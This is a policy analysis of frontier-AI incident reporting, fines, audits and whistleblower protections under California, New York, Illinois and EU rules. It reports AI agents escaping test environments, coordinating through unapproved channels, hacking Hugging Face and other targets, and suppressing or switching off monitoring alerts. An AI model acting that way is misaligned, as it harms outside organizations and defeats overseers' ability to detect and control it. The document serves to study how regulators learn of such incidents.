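New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state's office may share them with other government bodies, including the state attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. In Europe, reports go to the AI Office and, where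 relevant, national authorities, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

Federal rules could eventually replace reporting to California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows it then counts as complying with SB 53, even if the federal rules don't require reports to the state. This would spare companies from filing twice, but the state could lose evidence it wanted for its own lawmaking.

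The argument for confidentiality is that companies will report more candidly if they don't expect their reports to appear in a newspaper or be quoted in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reports to a proposed federal database could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system reduces this risk, because a company that took part, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably.

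Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which notifying the regulator doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold. SB 53's reporting section has no similar assurance.

Secrecy hurts the companies that most need to learn from an incident. Suppose one developer finds that its model can switch off a monitoring program that several rivals also use. The rivals would want to know within days, but none of the reporting duties requires the developer to tell them, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to warn them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that companies report safety-critical information to other developers as well as to the government, and that independent experts receive the key points. Companies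 might resist telling competitors about their failures, and an attacker could use a detailed warning to repeat one. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by sending developers a short warning about the monitoring program without naming the company that reported it.

### What the public will learn

Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's first summary is due in January 2028 and will include any recommendations for changing the law. The EU code's commitment on incident reporting does not provide for a public summary.

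California had not published an official count of incident reports by early December 2026. Cal OES's reporting page has filing instructions but no figures, so outsiders could not tell whether any company had filed one.

Cal OES will find it hard to make the summaries both anonymous and informative. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers only five to eight companies. If a summary described an accident in a factory, readers could probably match it with news reports and identify the developer. Cal OES may therefore have to remove the details that other developers would find most useful.

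A count alone would protect companies better, but a low count would be hard to interpret. Zero reports could mean that the models behaved well, that the definitions excluded the incidents that occurred, or that companies failed to notice or report them. Cal OES could make the figure more useful by also counting reports from the public and events companies filed voluntarily, though SB 53 requires neither.

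### How much companies should have to report

A broader definition of an incident brings in more warnings, but it also overwhelms officials with reports that don't matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers see 2,000 unusual events a year, 20 of which are real warnings of a catastrophe. If the regulator has two analysts who together work 3,000 hours a year, and a careful review takes ten hours, they can review 300 reports a year.

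Suppose 2,000 events include 20 warnings, and analysts have time to read 300 reports. If companies report every event and the analysts choose 300 reports at random, they will find three warnings on average. If companies report only events that injure someone, the analysts might receive ten reports that include two warnings. A definition between these extremes could bring in 250 reports that include 12 warnings, and the analysts would have time to read every report.

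Good triage could make the broad definition the best of the three. If the analysts spent half an hour on each of the 2,000 reports, they would use 1,000 hours and still have time to review 200 carefully. If the 200 they picked in that quick check included 16 warnings, they would find all 16. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists triage among the choices California has to make early, because those choices will shape how the state manages risks for years.

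Triage requires skilled people, and the states are only starting to hire them. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to Cal OES. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An office of that size could probably handle the reports required under New York's narrow definition of an incident, but not thousands of reports.

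Thierer favors a narrow approach, focused on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. That would keep the workload down, but a narrow definition can leave out important events. California's definition excludes a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, even though such a theft is plainly important. These thefts should be rare, so including them would give Cal OES few extra reports, and some of those could be among the most urgent it receives.

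Near misses are harder to decide on. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Suppose agents sometimes escape their test environments, and one escape in 50 causes serious harm. A regulator that hears only about the harmful escapes will get its first report after 50 escapes, on average. If it hears about every escape, it can start looking for the common cause after two or three.

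None of the three sets of rules requires companies to report near misses in general, though the deception category in California and New York covers one kind. EU signatories include near-miss data when it seems connected to a serious incident they already have to report, so the AI Office may learn about these earlier warnings only after the harm has occurred.

Near misses are hard to define. A death is a definite event, but almost any software error could have led to something worse under other circumstances. Companies would interpret a compulsory rule differently, and the most conscientious would look the most dangerous because they would report the most. A voluntary channel avoids penalizing honest mistakes about what counts, but companies can ignore it.

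Lawmakers can make reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine such choices, including whether the agency that receives reports should also be a regulator. A company may be more willing to describe an embarrassing near miss to an agency that can't punish it. California partly separates these roles, since Cal OES collects the reports and the attorney general seeks penalties, but SB 53 lets Cal OES share reports with other state agencies.

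SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its compute threshold, but it has no similar provision for near misses involving frontier models. In November 2026 the state recommended expanding incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature required companies to report all such escapes, even those that hurt no one, California would have mandatory reporting for one well-defined kind of near miss.

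## What the reporting rules caught and missed in 2026

In July 2026, a little over six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet, which the test did not allow, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was the law's first serious test, and California did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

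### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Its fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to agents running on a research model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They passed messages to one another through unapproved channels, divided the work and targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of solutions. Over several days from 10 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for its internal messaging platform.

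Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was running the agent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

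OpenAI says that a security alert set off an investigation on 19 July, and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It could have known much sooner. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had also seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how much this mattered.

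The first public accounts left a lot out. The Record noted that the two companies described different routes into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI did not say what data its agents had reached or for how long. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies had pressed for more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, along with an independent investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research. So the public waited five weeks for the kind of facts that belong in an initial incident report under the EU code.

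### The missing element

State officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or gets hurt, and nobody had.

None of the other three categories fits much better. The category for stolen or altered model weights also requires an injury, and the agents targeted another company's data. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no public account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

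That leaves the deception category, which requires no injury or large loss. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply, because this was a hacking test. But a company could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Officials evidently did not think the category applied.

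A later discovery fits it more closely. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (as described in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents hid what they were doing, the only remaining question would be catastrophic risk, which the company is the first to judge. No public record shows whether OpenAI filed a report about the discovery.

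SB 53 also covers unreleased models, so running this test internally did not exempt it. OpenAI may have mentioned the July events in the confidential summaries of internal-use risks it sends to Cal OES.

### What reached the AI Office

The European rules caught the main event, the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) confirms this and argues that the act required the report, though it may not require one for future incidents.

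Anthropic also said on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This remark is weaker evidence about Anthropic than the reporting is about OpenAI, and a private notice is not necessarily a formal incident report. But if the official was right, both companies told the AI Office before 2 August, when it gained the power to fine them. A reporting duty can apparently have some effect on large companies before anyone can enforce it.

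Reporting did not work every time. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

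Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and adds that the act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, the company may have had nothing to report. But an outsider can't check that account without the kind of information an incident report would contain, and the AI Office learned of a possible attack four months late.

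The office then used its new powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in October. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the act applies to these cases. One difficulty is probably that its duties concern models on the EU market, while a research model that stays inside the company may never reach any market. The office was also hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune.

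Google and Meta also had incidents, listed with those at OpenAI and Anthropic in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). There is no public record of whether Google or Meta told the AI Office about theirs, or of any developer filing a critical safety incident report with Cal OES.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California learned more from an investigation than from SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened the investigation in September and announced a subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

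The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

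Hugging Face detected the attack first according to both the complaint and OpenAI, but the two differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In its August account, OpenAI says its own alert led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. The court may have to settle this, and the difference would also matter under a reporting law, since California's deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident.

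The most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also attributes the figure to company officials. The figure is hard to interpret without more detail, because an agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent breaking into another company might both count, though they call for very different responses.

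Bonta's office says it could not get that detail. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If the allegation is true, the state would have learned more from even 80 of SB 53's very short incident reports than it did from the subpoenas.

The suit relies on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. These older laws fit the case better because they don't require an injury or a billion-dollar loss. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its practices endanger the public, which would make the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. But a lawsuit is a slow way to gather information. This one began four months after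 the attack, and the company has good reason to contest what it must hand over.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

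The reply has some merit. OpenAI published more about its failure than any law required, and the state is now suing it over that failure. Companies that kept quiet about similar incidents may conclude they were right to. But this is a reason to require every developer to report such incidents, so that a company doesn't look worse than its rivals merely because it searched harder for them or was more open about them.

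### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI had already said in a post on 21 August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

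Those examples don't depend on anyone getting hurt. The proposal also deals with detection, which a wider definition of an incident does not. Detection matters because a company can only report incidents it notices, and OpenAI had left its reasoning monitors off during the July tests.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and raises the possibility that the company now wants rules its competitors would struggle to meet. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research at great cost. The executive Darren Kimura said competitors may not be able to absorb such costs. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking responsible a month after its models had hacked another company.

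None of this makes the proposal bad. The legislature could keep most of the burden off start-ups by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers. That would leave a gap, since a small company's agents can also escape a test. A lighter rule might require small developers to monitor only their riskiest tests, such as those that measure hacking ability with the usual safeguards turned off.

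### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded on 18 September by signing *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order refers to agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and to people's apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. It required the state's Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on whether several changes to the law were feasible and likely to work.

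The order asked about a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. This was close to an admission that the existing definition was too narrow. It also asked about placing independent verifiers inside the companies' labs, having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order told the agency to carry out two newly signed laws on outside verifiers and AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, by set dates.

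The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California published the resulting proposals on 18 November. They go well beyond wider incident reporting. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

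The Hugging Face case directly supports wider reporting. It also supports containment plans, because OpenAI's agents remained active in the company's own systems until 19 July. Shutdown authority is less obviously relevant. OpenAI began stopping the tests the day it understood that something was wrong, and the state didn't know about them until later, so a power to order a shutdown would have been useless without earlier information.

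The cap on recursive self-improvement needs a separate argument, because the Hugging Face attack was a failure to contain agents during a test and did not involve AI designing its successor. The governor's office says self-improvement could make such incidents more frequent and make it harder for people to see or control how the technology develops. That may be right, but it is a prediction, whereas the gap in the reporting rules is already visible.

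These are only recommendations for now. The legislature would have to pass a bill, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The quick move from incidents to proposals for much stricter rules will worry people who fear that disclosure leads to heavier regulation, but SB 53 did not require anyone to disclose the incidents that created the pressure in this case.

### A failed law or a fixable trigger?

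State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law, according to Pho. On this view, SB 53 failed its first real test because the most serious known loss of control over AI agents went unreported under a law meant to alert the state to such events. The public learned what it knows about the incident from Hugging Face, OpenAI's announcement, outside researchers and the Attorney General's investigators, and, as far as the public record shows, not from any SB 53 incident report.

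The more forgiving view is that legislators set the trigger too high and can lower it. Earlier drafts set a much lower threshold than the final bill, so a lower one was possible. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and say California still has more to do, including getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

The legislature could remove the injury condition and require a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model and the model enters someone else's computer system without permission. A broader rule would also drop the break-in requirement and cover any loss of control that extends outside the company. These rules would apply to the known incidents roughly as follows.

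| Incident | Reported to the AI Office? | SB 53 as it stands | If unauthorized entry were enough | If any loss of control reaching outsiders were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Anthropic models and three organizations | Told privately, according to a Commission official | Apparently not reportable | Reportable if the company lost control | Reportable if the company lost control |
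| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | No formal report by mid-September | Apparently not reportable | Disputed | Probably reportable |
| OpenAI agents and the German-language website | No | Apparently not reportable | Unclear | Probably reportable |

The fix is easy to write, at least for the worst cases, but it would not have produced a faster warning about Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, and the EU code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 25 July. A report would have given the state a formal record and a basis for follow-up questions, which has some value, but it would not have made Hugging Face safer.

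An earlier report could have made more difference. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission. If a reporting rule had covered that event, and the deadline had run from when the team saw it, Cal OES would have heard about it around 10 June, a month before the attack. An official who asked whether other agents could do the same might have prompted OpenAI to check. But this could easily have failed. Someone on the team would have had to recognize the event as reportable, at a company where the people running the July security response did not grasp its significance. Cal OES would then have needed the expertise to see why a few lines about a test mattered.

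A definition broad enough to cover the May event would also cover many minor ones. If a careful review takes ten hours, OpenAI's 80 losses of control would take 800 hours, which two analysts could manage. If each of the five to eight companies that Brookings thinks SB 53 covers reported as many, the total would be 4,000 to 6,400 hours, more than two people can work in a year. It is unclear what period the 80 cases cover or whether other companies have as many. Still, California could probably handle a much wider reporting trigger if it hired a few more analysts and sorted reports quickly.

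Europe's experience is the best reason to doubt that a new definition would be enough. The EU code already has low thresholds and covers suspected causes, yet the AI Office received no formal report on RubyGems or the German website. A company still has to notice an event and accept that it counts. OpenAI seems to have become better at noticing events. It now requires its reasoning monitors to run on all training and testing in which its more capable models can use tools, and it expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. But OpenAI set these rules itself and can relax them.

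The forgiving view is therefore right about the trigger but too optimistic about how much a better trigger would achieve alone. California would get more from a wider definition if it also adopted something like OpenAI's monitoring proposal and gave Cal OES clear authority to demand follow-up information. Those additions would cost companies more than SB 53 does now.

New York will soon have the same gap because its law uses the same categories of incident. The state's new office might be able to close it through its own rules, perhaps before California's legislature acts.

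## Penalties, auditors and whistleblowers

A company that writes its own safety report can leave out whatever looks bad. Readers have more reason to trust the report if someone is likely to notice an omission and the company would pay for it. Economists describe this as an expected penalty:

expected penalty = p × F

A company that cares only about money will hide a problem if doing so gains it more than p × F, where p is the chance that it gets caught and punished and F is what the punishment costs it. Legislators set the fines, which are part of F. Auditors and whistleblowers mainly raise p, because they can see things the company doesn't publish.

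### What the fines amount to

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or file a required document, report an incident or follow their own safety framework, or that make a false statement the law prohibits. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

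New York's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the state's act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk notes that it provides no way to enforce that ban. Under the act, a company could therefore face a penalty for misdescribing how it follows its framework but not how dangerous its model is.

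The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can impose a smaller penalty of its own, $1,000 a day, on a large developer that fails to keep a current disclosure statement on file or pay its share of the office's costs. A company that failed to comply for a year would owe $365,000 in penalties plus any unpaid fees.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

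The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, the revenue of a hypothetical company, and the approximate 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent.

| Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 53 hours | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes | 79 minutes | $600 million |
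| $350 billion | 90 seconds | 4.5 minutes | $10.5 billion |

If the hypothetical company has a 10% chance of being punished for one violation, its expected penalty is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. Even if punishment were certain, the California fine would be at most $1 million. The company takes in about $385 million a week, so that fine alone would rarely be a reason to delay a release. State fines will matter even less if the company's revenue keeps growing, whereas the EU's maximum fine rises with revenue.

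A court could multiply the state fines by finding many violations. A false statement repeated in ten model reports, for example, might count as ten violations. A judgment could also damage a company's reputation with customers, investors and staff, and that could hurt it far more than the fine. Under the state laws, the chance of exposure therefore matters more than the size of the penalty, and that chance depends on who can examine what the company is doing.

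### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies, demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and ask for access to the model's source code. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a model's risks or, in serious cases, to withdraw the model from the European market. Neither California's Attorney General nor New York's has a comparable power under the transparency laws.

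The office's main public step so far is the request for information it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organizations' systems. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply can be fined for that alone. No fine against a model developer was on the public record by early December. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the absence of fines is still weak evidence of how strict the office will be.

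### The complaint against OpenAI

In the best-known allegation that a developer broke SB 53, The Midas Project said OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them for that model.

SB 53's penalties remain untested after eleven months. There is no public record of a penalty or of a decision clearing the company, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

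The complaint raises the question of whether SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's conduct as well as its statements, which a court may eventually have to decide. The law excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't seem to excuse a failure to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief that the safeguards weren't necessary might therefore protect what it said about the release but not the release itself. The company would still have a defense if a court accepted its reading of the framework.

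The Midas Project relied on documents that OpenAI had published. If a company skips a safeguard and writes nothing about it, only someone with inside access is likely to notice.

### Outside tests in Europe

Evaluations and audits are the two main kinds of outside check. An evaluator tests a model, for example by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. An auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. A model can pass its evaluation while the company fails its audit, or the reverse.

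The EU code mainly requires evaluation. Signatories must test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders test it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none.

The company picks the evaluators and would normally pay them. They should get enough access to evaluate the model properly, which can include versions with few safeguards. Their findings go into the model report, which the AI Office can read. The office can also commission its own evaluation, the only outside check in any of these rules where the company doesn't choose the evaluator.

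### The audits that California and New York dropped

Both states came close to requiring audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had followed their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing. The auditor would have had access to any reasonably necessary materials, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. New York's original RAISE Act also required an annual audit by a firm the developer hired, but the March 2026 amendments removed that requirement.

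The committee's analysis lists several other California bills that lost their audit clauses or failed. It suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could carry out audits, what standards they would follow, and who would hold auditors accountable, rather than a lack of interest. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce had written that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance had called it immature a year earlier, in comments quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

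This objection is fair as a description, but it is partly circular. Few firms will train AI auditors while no law requires an audit.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the act follows the California and New York laws. It uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and scale of fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

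The new requirement is an annual compliance audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

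The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and model security, though they could also make it hard for an auditor to compare documents or get a second opinion.

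The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, give the company's reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, so officials may know less about the company than the auditor it hired.

The first of the audit's two other limits is its scope. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, has auditors check compliance with the section on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries, but incident reporting is in a separate section. If the final act keeps that wording, an auditor might never have to check whether a company reported its incidents.

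The second is that an auditor can only hold a company to the promises in its framework, so the audit is much more useful when those promises are specific. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an independent auditor would have had to decide whether the company departed from its framework and explain why. But the answer might have come months after the release, because the audits are annual.

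The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies to start looking for auditors early, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

### California builds a profession first

California regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, saying recent incidents had reinforced the need for meaningful safeguards, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

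SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets such an organization accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. The law states that no developer has to hire one, and it gives the auditors no right of access, so they can see only what the company agrees to show them.

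A company therefore needs some other reason to volunteer for an audit, and the legislature kept reducing the legal protection it would get in return. An early version of SB 813 made certification a defense against lawsuits over harm caused by a model. A later version created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, a court treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive. This is safer for injured people, because a carelessly issued certificate can't block their claims, but it gives companies less reason to pay for one.

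AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors who check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may do this work (enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may not review its own work, or assign someone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. It must also report any gaps in the evidence or access it received, which would at least show when a company had kept something back. But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the company, not to the state or the public.

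The limits on auditors going to work for the companies they audit became weaker as the bill moved forward. The April 2025 version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The enacted text bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so they could apply as soon as it ends. A longer ban would make auditors harder to recruit, because so few people have the right skills and many of them would want to work for an AI developer at some point.

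OpenAI supported both laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance opposed them, saying that a Californian regime would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. The objection has some merit, although SB 813 directs the agency to draw on existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable. The timing is also awkward, because Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open.

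### The White House accord

AI companies may hire the first auditors under a voluntary federal agreement. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

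Because the companies hire the auditors, they presumably pick and pay them, and the auditors' access will depend largely on their contracts. The commitments are voluntary, so a company would not be breaking a law by giving its auditor very little to look at. But it might be misleading customers or investors if it publicly claimed the audit was thorough.

| Check | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see |
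|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: outside evaluation | Company | Normally the company | The model, with enough access to test it properly |
| AI Office: its own evaluation | AI Office | AI Office | The model, and source code if requested |
| Illinois: annual audit from 2028 | Company | Company | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules |
| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | Whatever the company agrees to show |
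| White House accord | Company | Presumably the company | Depends on the contract |

### Who should pick and pay

In almost every row, an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. There are perhaps five to eight large developers it could work for, so losing one would hurt its business.

Anthropic proposed a partial answer in June 2026, in a policy framework quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governments could fund evaluators directly or have developers pay into a common pool, so that no evaluator depended on a single company for funding. Evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. They would publish their own review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions, and could say anything that didn't reveal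 confidential details. Such an audit would be far more informative than a report that goes only to the company.

Anthropic, which made the proposal, can afford audits better than a smaller rival could. But the proposal would also expose Anthropic to public criticism that it couldn't edit.

The Great American AI Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have a federal center license the verifiers, receive their results and refer problems to the Attorney General. Developers would still choose a verifier, but a lenient one could lose its license. Verification would happen every six months, which would suit fast progress better than Illinois's annual audit.

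### Who can speak up under SB 53

Employees can notice things an auditor would never think to ask about. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission. An annual audit would probably have come too late to help.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

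Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who makes a report. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, and this is the only part of SB 53 that doesn't depend on the Attorney General deciding to act.

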